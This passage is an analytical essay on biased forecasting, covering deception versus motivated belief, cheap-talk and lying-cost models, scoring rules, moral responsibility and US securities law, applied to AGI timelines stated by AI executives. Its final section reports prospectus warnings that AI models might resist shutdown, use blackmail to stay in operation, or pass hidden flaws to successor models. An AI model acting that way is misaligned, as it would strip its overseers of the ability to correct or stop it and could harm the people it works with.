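Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about whether the estimates are biased. If scope usually grows, estimates that regularly leave out the growth are regularly too low. But this doesn't show that planners are lying, because they could leave the growth out either on purpose or because they didn't think of it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo concede this when they write that planners underestimate such risks "deliberately or not".

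### When to expect delusion and when deception

In the same article, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo ask two questions about the forecaster's situation instead of asking whether she made an error or lied. The first is whether she can learn, which is possible only if similar problems come up often and their results are quick and clear. The second is whether her incentives match those of the people who rely on the forecast.

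| | Incentives match | Incentives conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick, frequent feedback** | Little bias: weather forecasts | Mostly deception: release dates for computer games |
| **Slow or rare feedback** | Mostly delusion: owners of small new businesses | Both, with the largest errors: new kinds of chemical plant, rail lines |

Game companies release many titles and know how long they take, yet they keep announcing release dates they miss, apparently to discourage customers from buying a rival's game. Small business owners mostly risk their own money. A third of entrepreneurs think they are certain to succeed, although more than 80 per cent of such ventures fail. The second example is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because an owner who needs a bank loan also has reason to exaggerate.

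Their best evidence compares rail with roads. Rail forecasts overestimated passenger numbers by about 100 per cent on average, while road traffic forecasts showed no such bias. Rail projects usually compete for limited national grants, whereas road agencies more often receive a fixed sum to divide among their projects. In a study of 234 traffic forecasts, people cited deliberate slanting as a main cause of the error for 25 per cent of rail projects and for no road projects. Unlike the cost record alone, this comparison links the size of the error to the incentive. It doesn't isolate the incentive, though, because governments also build more roads than railways and so have more chances to learn.

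AGI forecasts by company founders belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Nobody has yet seen AGI arrive, it may be years before the forecasts can be checked, and money depends on them. The framework therefore predicts that misreporting and motivated belief are both common among founders, but it doesn't show whether a particular founder is doing either.

### What a one-sided record establishes

If *a* is the actual outcome, a forecast's error splits into three parts:

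*r* − *a* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *u*) + (*u* − *a*)

The last part is luck, the gap between the outcome and what the evidence supported. Over many separate forecasts, good and bad luck should roughly cancel, and whatever remains is bias. A forecaster who is equally likely to err in either direction has only about a 1 per cent chance of erring in a given direction on at least nine of ten forecasts. Luck is not a serious explanation when the errors on 86 per cent of 258 projects fall on the same side.

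That calculation assumes the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Ten predictions about AI in the same year may all fail because of one chip shortage, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single prediction.

Even a long record gives only the total bias, (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *u*). If projects cost 28 per cent more than estimated on average, the planners may have believed every estimate or none of them. Selection can also produce overruns even if the average forecaster is unbiased. Suppose ten cities each plan a railway that will cost $100 million, and their honest estimates are spread evenly from $82 million to $118 million. The government funds the three cheapest, at $82 million, $86 million and $90 million, and they go over budget by 22, 16 and 11 per cent. Selection would also make rail look worse than roads, because rail projects compete for money, though it would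 not explain why some people said that the forecasts had been slanted. Investors who fund the founders with the earliest AGI dates would be selecting in the same way.

A record of failed AGI dates is also skewed, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can only be proved wrong for being too early. A forecast of 2025 has already failed, but nobody can yet show that 2060 is too late. The failures would all lie on one side even if forecasters as a group were unbiased. Predictions that can fail in either direction within a year or two, such as a score on a named test or the number of jobs lost in an occupation, give a fairer record. The investigator has to collect all of them, since speakers tend to repeat the ones that came true and critics the ones that didn't.

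## How much to discount in each case

A record of errors measures a forecaster's total bias, which a listener can subtract from the next forecast. If an executive's dates have been five years too early on average, the listener can add five years. This works well if the executive lies by a steady amount, because his dates still move with his evidence, but badly if he believes his dates, because part of the evidence never affected them.

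### Two executives hear the same news

Suppose two executives both start with 2040 as their date for AGI, and an early arrival suits them both. Each piece of evidence for an early arrival (good news) should move their date four years earlier, and each piece of bad news should move it four years later. The first executive is a liar, who updates correctly in private but announces a date five years earlier than the one she believes. The second is a motivated believer, who says exactly what he believes but underweights bad news. Good news moves his date the full four years earlier, while bad news moves it only one year later.

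Now suppose one good item and four bad ones arrive. The evidence supports 2040 − 4 + 16 = 2052. The liar says 2047, and listeners who know she takes five years off can add them back to get 2052. The believer counts the bad news as 4 years instead of 16, so he arrives at 2040 − 4 + 4 = 2040, the same forecast he would have given with no news.

| News | Evidence supports | Liar says | Believer says |
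|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Two good | 2032 | 2027 | 2032 |
| One good, one bad | 2040 | 2035 | 2037 |
| One good, four bad | 2052 | 2047 | 2040 |
| Two good, eight bad | 2064 | 2059 | 2040 |

The liar's date is five years too early in every row. When the believer says 2040, the right correction could be zero, 12 or 24 years, and a listener who hears only the date can't tell which. The believer's belief gap, *b* − *u*, grows by three years with every bad item. Evenly mixed news should leave his date unchanged, but each pair of good and bad items moves it three years earlier, so it gets further from what the evidence supports as he learns more.

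A liar and a believer need different treatment even when their average bias is the same. Suppose five items of news arrive, each equally likely to be good or bad. The believer's forecast will be 7.5 years early on average, and the liar always subtracts 7.5 years from hers. Adding 7.5 years to the liar's date makes it match the evidence exactly every time. Adding 7.5 years to the believer's date brings it within a year and a half of the evidence in five cases out of eight. But it is still 4.5 years early if four of the five items are bad, and 7.5 years early if all five are. The error is largest when the news is most one-sided, whether good or bad.

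The quarter is an invented figure, and experimenters have found much smaller distortions. A milder rule would lose less information, but in the same way. One person can also both believe and lie. A believer whose real forecast was 2040 might subtract five years and say 2035, and persuading him to be frank would remove only five of the 17 years of error.

The example assumes that the liar has worked out the right answer. A bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense has no more accurate private estimate, so adding five years to his answer doesn't recover one.

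### What free talk can convey

The example assumes that the liar subtracts five years whatever her listeners do. In practice, once she learns that they add five years, she has a reason to subtract ten, and then they have a reason to add ten. Economists study the outcome using models of cheap talk, in which speakers face no direct penalty for lying and listeners cannot check what they say.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing what it does. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the true value falls in.

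Suppose, for example, that a founder's private date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2030 to 2050, and she wants listeners to settle on a date two years earlier than hers, but no earlier, because investors who expect too much may desert her. Listeners can then trust her to say "early" or "late", as long as both sides understand the dividing line to be 2044. On hearing "early" they settle on 2037, the midpoint of 2030 to 2044, and on hearing "late" they settle on 2047. A founder who privately expects 2044 wants them to believe 2042, which is five years from both, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. A founder with an earlier date prefers "early" and one with a later date prefers "late", so no founder gains by using the wrong word.

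She can't convey anything more precise. If listeners believed exact dates, a founder who expected 2049 would say 2047, and listeners would soon stop taking the dates at face value. Three ranges don't work either when she wants listeners to expect a date two years earlier than she does. If she wanted their estimate to be only one year early, three ranges would work, with divisions at about 2041 and 2047. If she wanted it to be five years early, the dividing line between two ranges would move to 2050, so every founder would say "early" and listeners would learn nothing from it. Sobel and Crawford proved, under some further assumptions, that the closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender can convey.

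If a speaker wants listeners to believe the earliest possible date regardless of the truth, they learn nothing from her forecast. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of job applicants who can freely claim any level of skill. They would all make whichever claim brought the highest wage, so employers would ignore the claims and pay everyone the same. Talk can also fail between people with identical interests. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and they are then right to ignore her.

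Such a speaker may still be believable about the order of events. *Signaling Games* describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who cannot credibly give the size of either of two quantities can credibly say which is larger. A founder who wants every milestone to look close may have no reason to lie about whether AI will automate programming or biology research first. This depends on her exaggerating how close each one is by about the same amount, which she would not do if her company sold only programming tools.

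### When lying has a price

Lying in a public forecast almost always has some drawback for the forecaster. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds such a drawback to Crawford and Sobel's model. It might be the risk of punishment after an audit, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying, and it grows faster as the lie gets bigger. In the equilibria Kartik studied, almost every sender exaggerates, but receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so the exaggeration does not systematically deceive them.

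A simple version explains why the liar might keep to five years. Suppose a founder wants listeners to believe a date *L* years earlier than her own, and her loss is the square of the distance between what they believe and what she wants. If she subtracts *s* years from her date, lying costs her another *ks*², where *k* measures how costly lying is. Listeners add *d* years to whatever she says, so her total loss is

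(*L* + *d* − *s*)² + *ks*²

Suppose a forecaster wants listeners to expect a date *L* years earlier than the one she believes, and listeners add *d* years to whatever date she gives. She does best by subtracting *s* = (*L* + *d*)/(1 + *k*) years from the date she believes, where *k* measures how heavily lying is penalized. Listeners recover her true date only if *d* equals *s*, which happens when both equal *L*/*k*. If *L* is five years and *k* is 1, she subtracts five years and they add five. If lying is penalized half as heavily, both figures become ten.

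A forecaster who gives a date for AGI five years earlier than she expects gains nothing if her listeners add the five years back, but she can't stop. If she gave her true date and they still added five years, they would think she expected AGI five years later than she does. Any forecaster who is more candid than her colleagues has the same problem as long as her audience discounts all their forecasts by the same amount.

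A fixed correction works better on a claim that AGI will arrive in 2045 than on a claim that it is months away, because nobody can forecast a date that has already passed. Suppose that in 2026 every founder tries to name a date five years earlier than the one they privately expect. Founders who expect AGI in 2029 and 2031 would both have to say "this year", and listeners couldn't tell them apart. Kartik proved that when claims have an upper limit, some senders must bunch together at the strongest claims, however large the penalty for lying. Earlier work that he cites had found that listeners could undo all the exaggeration if claims had no upper limit.

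Kartik also allows for listeners who take every claim at face value. A speaker who might be facing one has a reason to limit her exaggeration, because such a listener may end up believing something more extreme than she wants him to. Cautious listeners can still discount her claims, but credulous ones are deceived. In the American data on stock recommendations, large traders behaved like the cautious listeners and small traders like the credulous ones.

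### Not knowing the stake

Listeners who discount a claim need to know how much the speaker gains from it. Suppose half of all founders report their dates honestly and the other half subtract ten years, so the average bias is five years. A listener who hears 2040 and adds five years will guess that the speaker believes 2045. The speaker believes either 2040 or 2050, so the guess will always be wrong by five years.

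Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who don't know whether an analyst's interests match theirs. They found that even slight uncertainty about this prevents the analyst from revealing everything she knows, so she gives coarse ratings such as "buy" and "hold" instead. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly deliver unfavourable news but never favourable news, because a dishonest analyst would deliver that too.

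Forecasts that are unwelcome to the speaker therefore deserve a smaller discount. If an executive pushes back his AGI forecast even though his company needs investors to expect AGI soon, strategic misreporting is an unlikely explanation. If he is a motivated believer, the evidence probably justified an even later date. In the example, a believer who moves his date back one year has seen evidence that justifies moving it back four. To apply this rule, the listener has to know which forecasts those are, and with AI that can be unclear.

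Company accounts pose the same problem. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain that investors who have only a rough idea of a manager's incentives can't remove the bias from his reports, so the bias in effect adds noise. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, examine people who differ in how easily they can game a signal. As the stakes rise, observers learn more from the signal about who is good at gaming it and less about what they wanted to know. Adding observers can also make the signal less informative for the existing ones. So a founder's forecast to a few engineers may become less reliable once she knows investors will hear it too.

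### When the speaker learns of the discount

Telling listeners about a speaker's stake could make it harder for them to discount by the right amount, according to experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, by Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, describes the design of this and a later study. Some participants estimated a value, such as the money in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had studied the jar up close. The experimenters paid the estimators for accuracy but paid some advisers more when the estimators guessed too high.

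These advisers suggested higher figures than advisers without a conflict, and much higher figures still when the estimators knew about the payment. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. In the worked example, suppose listeners start adding five years and the liar responds by subtracting 12 years instead of five. Her 2052 becomes 2040, they believe 2045, and they are seven years off instead of five.

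Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, as a liar would. They also feel freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, and may do so without noticing. The experiments don't show how much each reason contributed.

Others have found that disclosure reduces bias, especially when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and many gave figures outside it, so feedback often showed listeners that the adviser had lied in the previous round. In Church and Kuang's, the system automatically penalised a bad adviser whenever the investor asked for a penalty. Church and Kuang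 acknowledged that real investors often can't tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-wrote the experiments he is defending, but readers can check his point against the designs. Disclosure seems to work when listeners can detect lies, and they can't yet do that with a founder's forecast for 2035.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. Cain and Banker cite classic research in which a figure influenced people even after a clear warning that it was random. Someone who knows that a founder's forecast of 2030 is worthless may still guess an earlier date than if he had not heard it.

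### What bets and scoring rules recover

Instead of estimating the size of a lie, a listener can make lying expensive. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to how close their stated probabilities come to what happens. The Brier rule, for example, charges the square of the miss. If a founder believes that AGI by 2035 has probability *b* and states *p*, her expected charge is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*²

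Her average charge is lowest when her answer *p* equals her belief *b*, and any other answer adds (*p* − *b*)². If she thinks the probability is 20 per cent and says 50, she adds 0.3² = 0.09. If each point costs her $1,000, exaggerating costs her $90 on average. She will still exaggerate if convincing investors is worth more than that to her, so the payment has to be large or the answer has to be private.

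A large enough payment for accuracy would make the liar in the worked example report 2052 instead of 2047, but the believer would still say 2040 and expect to win. Bets and scoring rules therefore close the misreporting gap but not the belief gap, as happened with the overconfident participants in Munich. In the lottery method that Schwardmann and van der Weele used there, the best answer didn't depend on the participant's attitude to risk. With an ordinary bet, a cautious person may turn down favourable odds on a forecast she sincerely believes.

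For the same reason, sincerity is poor evidence of accuracy. In the worked example, the sincere executive's forecast is 12 years off the evidence and the liar's is five years off. Cain and Banker note that even many of those who rated the energy company Enron a "strong buy" before it collapsed plausibly believed their own advice. But listeners often take sincerity as a sign of accuracy. Loewenstein and colleagues report that patients readily accept that industry payments may bias doctors in general, but most resist the idea that their own doctor is biased. They suggest that this is partly because people assume bias comes from deliberate deception. A patient who assumes this and finds his doctor honest will conclude that she is unbiased.

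### Ten colleagues who agree

Agreement among insiders is reassuring only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each employee's forecast date combines an error that everyone at the company shares, typically six years, with a personal error, typically three years. A single employee's typical error is then √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 years. Averaging ten employees' dates reduces the personal part to 3/√10, or about 0.9 years, but doesn't change the shared part, so the typical error is still about 6.1 years. If the errors had been fully independent, averaging would have reduced the typical error to about 2.1 years.

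Agreement can be more informative when the worry is lying. In the two-sender models in *Signaling Games*, two people both know the truth and answer separately. If their biases are small, the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither of them likes, so both may do best to answer honestly. An investor could question a company's chief scientist and its finance chief separately and refuse to invest if their forecast dates conflict. This could expose liars who hadn't agreed on a story, but it wouldn't help with two believers who have talked each other into the same date.

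Forecasts from people selected for their optimism need a different correction. In the earlier example, a company chooses from a hundred equally informed researchers and hires only those who expect AGI around 2030. The best estimate from the whole group's evidence is the average of all hundred forecasts, 2040, so a listener needs to consider what the people the company would have turned away think. Adding ten years to every employee's date would be wrong for an accountant who expects 2040 and took the job for the salary. It would also be too much if the staff know things that the others don't.

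Changes in the optimists' forecasts need no correction, because nothing has distorted how they read new evidence. If one of them moves a forecast from 2030 to 2034 after a disappointing year, readers can take the whole four-year shift at face value.

### Correcting from the record alone

A forecaster's motives are hard to establish, but listeners don't need to know them if they have a long enough record of her resolved forecasts. If it rained on 55 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, they can treat her 70 per cent as 55, whether she exaggerates to sell umbrellas or believes her own forecasts.

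This can work even for the motivated believer. Suppose he makes many forecasts, each after exactly five pieces of news. A listener who compared his dates with the outcomes would find that, on average, events he forecast for 2035 happened in 2044, those he forecast for 2040 happened in 2052, and those he forecast for 2045 happened in 2060. The correction grows from 9 years to 15, but the listener can read it off the record without asking why he makes the error. If the amount of news varied from one forecast to the next, the record would show only the average outcome for each date he gave, and some of the error would remain.

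The objection is right that the cause of a bias doesn't matter when a forecaster has a long record in stable conditions, but it does matter when conditions change. A liar who learns that listeners have started adding five years to her forecasts may subtract more, and one who sells her shares may stop lying. In either case, a correction based on her old forecasts would fail. A believer isn't trying to offset anyone's discount, so his bias will probably continue after people notice it, though it could change if he moved to a job that rewarded the opposite view.

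We have no such record for AGI forecasts. If luck alone typically moves an outcome by ten years either way, 25 independent resolved forecasts would let us estimate a forecaster's average bias to within about two years (10/√25). But AGI will arrive at most once. If an executive has given ten different dates over a decade, the same event will settle them all, and the same luck will affect all ten errors. And people who define AGI differently may not agree that it has arrived.

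Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. It would take around a hundred comparable cases to tell whether events a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time or only 5. No such set of cases exists for AI catastrophes, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. A warning can also lead companies to take precautions, so if no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show the warning was exaggerated.

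Short-range predictions build up a track record, and using it to correct a forecaster's other predictions is better than making no correction. But the same correction may not apply to forecasts with slower feedback and more room for interpretation. Someone who accurately predicts next year's test scores could still predict AGI far too early.

When a forecaster has no track record, a listener who suspects motivated belief does better to ask for the evidence than for the predicted date. Loewenstein and colleagues found that second opinions from people with no stake help patients judge how much a conflict of interest has affected the advice they received. An outsider who saw a company's test results could similarly help listeners judge how much the company's stake has affected its timeline. The company will still choose which results to show, however. *Signaling Games* compares such evidence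 to playing the piano, which proves that the player is at least that good. A demonstration likewise proves that a model can do the task shown, but any bad news is more likely to be in the tests the company left out.

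## Holding a forecaster responsible in each case

A listener who has discounted a forecast correctly may still want to know whether the forecaster did anything wrong. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford describes a ship-owner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that needs frequent repairs. People have warned him that it may not be safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages, that Providence will protect so many families, and that he shouldn't suspect the builders of dishonesty. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

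Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He came to his belief by stifling doubts he could have investigated. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely, on this voyage and many later ones, and says that the owner is just as guilty but nobody will find out. Similarly, if an executive talks himself into expecting AGI in 2030 and it does arrive then, his grounds for expecting it were no better than if it hadn't.

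One might object that the owner's fault lies in what he did, not what he believed, since he could have trusted the ship and still paid for an inspection. Clifford agrees that he had a duty to inspect the ship whatever he believed, but thinks that someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate fairly. The debating experiments partly support this, since 15 minutes of preparing one side was enough to shift people's views of the facts.

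A more serious reply is that people can't choose their beliefs. William Alston, in *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification* (1988), asks whether readers could believe that the United States is still a British colony if they were offered 500 million dollars to do so. They couldn't, however much they wanted the money. At most, people influence their beliefs indirectly, through what they read, whom they ask and which tests they run. On this view, we can blame the ship-owner for not ordering the inspection, but we can blame him for his belief only if an inspection would have changed it.

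Even this may ask too much of people who don't notice their own bias. Neil Levy argues in *Self-Deception and Moral Responsibility* (2004) that we can blame people for failing to re-examine a belief only if they have some doubt about it and see that the matter is important. The ship-owner meets both conditions. Mele's self-deceiver may have no doubts, because favourable evidence strikes her as more vivid. She is easier to excuse than an executive who heard his research team's objections and then stopped inviting the team to meetings.

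Clifford's general rule is that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Nobody has enough evidence to be sure of a date for AGI, but a forecaster can still follow the rule by believing only as much as the evidence supports, which may be a wide range of years. She breaks it if she narrows the range to one convenient year.

### What counts as fraud

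US securities law treats liars and sincere believers differently. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. Investors who sue under it must show that they relied on the statement, that it caused their loss, and that the speaker acted with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.

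The Supreme Court required more than negligence in Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976). The president of a brokerage firm had stolen money that customers thought he was investing for them, and had forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors, arguing that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked into this odd rule.

The Court left open whether recklessness was enough, and the appeals courts have since accepted an extreme form of it. Under a widely used definition from Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical (1977), the speaker must depart so far from ordinary care that he creates a danger of misleading investors. He must also know of that danger, or it must be so obvious that he must have known, which is close to requiring actual knowledge. In Tellabs v. Makor (2007), the Supreme Court added that investors must allege facts that make scienter at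 least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Defendants who forecast AGI too early can nearly always offer honest optimism as the innocent explanation.

Courts also dismiss lawsuits based on puffery, meaning praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In a 2009 case against JPMorgan Chase, an appeals court treated the bank's statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management as puffery. "Our models will transform the world" would probably be puffery too. "We expect AGI within three years" is harder to dismiss because it contains a number, though a company that never defined AGI could argue that nobody could have relied on the forecast.

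### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, because companies that feared lawsuits over every missed projection were reluctant to publish any. The statute calls them forward-looking statements and protects a company from private lawsuits over them in either of two situations:

- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ.
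- The investors fail to prove that the speaker, or the executive who approved the statement, had actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

The actual-knowledge test is stricter than scienter, because recklessness doesn't satisfy it. Because the statute joins its two conditions with "or", most appeals courts that have considered the question have concluded that a forecast with good enough warnings is protected even if the speaker knew it was false. But some do not count a warning as meaningful if it presents as a mere possibility something the company knows has already happened.

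The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also doesn't restrict lawsuits brought by the SEC itself. It may not cover every AGI forecast. The statute lists statements about a company's plans for its products and its future economic performance, a description that fits "we will build AGI within three years" better than a prediction of when the industry as a whole will build it.

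### When a sincere opinion misleads

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in its share offering documents that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in those documents even if it did not intend to deceive.

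In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A statement that begins "We believe" is false if the speaker doesn't believe it or if it also contains a false statement of fact. A sincere opinion can still mislead investors, who expect it to have a reasonable basis. The company may be liable if it leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion that conflict with what investors would assume. For example, a company could mislead investors by saying it believes it is complying with the law when it hasn't consulted a lawyer or its lawyers have advised otherwise.

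The Court also said that a company need not mention every fact that cuts against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer, because investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. Investors also consider hedges and how formal the setting is. Several appeals courts have since applied parts of Omnicare to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5, but those claims still require scienter.

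### Three executives who say the same thing

Suppose the evidence supports AGI in eight years, and the chief executives of three AI companies each say, "We expect AGI within three years."

The first is a liar, who privately expects it in eight years and has said so in an email to her finance chief. The second is a self-deceiver, who has read all his company's test results, found reasons to dismiss the bad ones, and believes what he says. The third has avoided the evidence. Her staff told her that a planned evaluation would probably show progress slowing, so she cancelled it, and she still believes her three-year forecast. All three mislead investors by five years, but the misreporting gap, *r* − *b*, is five years for the liar and zero for the other two.

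| Rule | Liar | Self-deceiver | Evidence avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, without the safe harbour | Liable, if investors can prove what she believed | Probably not liable | Possibly liable, for recklessness or wilful blindness |
| Safe harbour, for a company already listed | May escape if she gave specific warnings | Protected | Probably protected |
| Section 11, if the statement is in an IPO prospectus | Company liable, because "we expect" is false | Company liable if it left out facts that undercut the basis of the forecast | Company probably liable if it left out the cancelled evaluation |

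Whether the avoider is responsible depends on the test for wilful blindness. The leading definition comes from a patent case, Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), in which a company had copied SEB's deep fryer and didn't tell the lawyer it hired to search for patents that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The avoider meets both conditions, but a busy executive who never thought to order an evaluation meets neither.

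It is less clear whether wilful blindness counts as the "actual knowledge" that removes the safe harbour. In Intel v. Sulyma (2020), a pension law case, the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean real awareness, but left open whether evidence of wilful blindness could help to prove it. Both a forecaster who avoided learning the truth and the investors suing her would therefore rely on the ruling.

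The Omnicare rule comes closest to Clifford's argument because it lets investors question how a sincere speaker formed an opinion. But it wouldn't cover every self-deceiver. If his company published all its test results, good and bad, and he merely read them too hopefully, he left out nothing that investors would expect to know.

### Why not knowing can pay

A law that punished only knowing falsehood would give executives a reason not to check their forecasts. Suppose a chief executive can raise an extra $1 billion as long as she can honestly say "within three years". She could order an internal study, which she thinks has a 40 per cent chance of contradicting that date. If it does, she must give up the money or lie. Ordering the study therefore costs her $400 million on average (0.4 × $1 billion). If the study would improve the company's planning by only $100 million, she is better off without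 it. The expected penalty for not checking would have to exceed $300 million to make the study worth ordering.

People avoid inconvenient facts for much smaller sums. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took the $5. A second group didn't know how their choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half of this group didn't click, and most of those who didn't took the $6.

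Heavier penalties for lying could also encourage motivated belief, since they give people more reason to believe their own pitch. In *Organized Illusions* (1997), the legal scholar Donald Langevoort argued that companies often mislead investors because their managers share an overoptimistic view. He argued that this optimism can help the company by keeping people committed. The threat of a fraud charge has little effect on managers who think they are telling the truth.

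US law doesn't punish only those who knowingly make false statements. In Aaron v. SEC (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can act against some misleading statements in the sale of securities without proving scienter (intent to deceive). Section 11 of the Securities Act goes further. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability if they had, "after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe and did believe" that the documents were accurate. The ship-owner would fail this test because he believed without investigating.

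Still, there is a good reason not to punish every sincere error. Executives who risked a lawsuit whenever they were wrong would stop making forecasts, or hedge them until they were useless, and investors would know less. A duty to investigate is easier to defend, because people can choose to order a study but can't choose what to believe.

### Remedies for lying

A remedy for misreporting has to reveal the forecast the speaker is withholding. Penalties deter lying only if someone can prove what the speaker believed, and access to internal forecasts would provide that proof. Companies certainly keep such forecasts for their revenue. In December 2026 a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion was nearly 20 per cent below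 its internal outlook. Outsiders learned of that outlook through a leak. They sometimes learn of others through lawsuits, as when the Musk v. Altman trial made some of OpenAI's private records public.

If regulators required AI companies to publish the AGI dates they use for internal planning, staff would soon write those forecasts with investors in mind. The Merrill Lynch emails were revealing because the people who wrote them didn't expect them to be published. A company could instead give its planning forecasts to an auditor, who would compare them with the chief executive's public statements and publish only serious discrepancies. Staff would then have less reason to distort the forecasts, though the company might stop writing down anything inconvenient.

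### Remedies for motivated belief

None of this would help with a self-deceiver, whose internal forecast matches his public one. He needs something that changes how he handles the evidence.

Dated forecasts with clear definitions make it possible for him to be wrong. "Within three years" has a deadline, but "AGI" needs a test that he accepts in advance. Even then he may not learn much. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experts who explained away failed predictions by saying they had been almost right, or wrong only about the timing. An AGI forecaster can always use the excuse about timing. Predictions for the next six months would give him more misses to explain and make them harder to explain away.

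Outside reviewers can notice evidence that a forecaster has dismissed, as long as they choose what to look at. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could see the poor results as well as the good ones. These evaluators would be less useful if the company picked them for their views, or if they came to depend on it for their income.

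Having to justify their judgements to others can also help people, depending on when they learn that they must. Tetlock gave participants evidence about a murder case in different orders (*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, 1983). Participants who didn't expect to explain their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to explain them did not, but telling people after they had read the evidence made no difference. The result of the lawsuit experiment also depended on what people knew before they read the evidence.

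Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under particular conditions. People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they mustn't know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments to defend it.

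A chief executive on a call with investors meets almost none of these conditions. She committed to a date long ago, and she knows her audience wants AGI soon. Pressing her to justify the date may only make her more convinced of it. Accountability would probably do more good with a company's junior forecasters if they knew, before seeing a new model's results, that they would have to explain their reasoning to a panel whose views they didn't know.

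The review is a limited guide to AI companies. Most of the studies involved students making judgements that took minutes. Accountability also made some biases worse. For example, people who expected to justify themselves sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant information. Holding forecasters accountable also can't give them knowledge they lack, and nobody has much experience of forecasting AGI.

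### Anthropic's prospectus

Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in early June 2026 that they had submitted preliminary IPO filings, which were not yet public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made no final decision on timing. By December its chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer aimed to list the company that year, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. OpenAI's draft filing apparently remained confidential.

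Anthropic's prospectus is public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In November, the company raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an IPO, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy. It also warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures.

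CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic adds that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company tells investors that deciding whether a model is safe to release involves judgement calls, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

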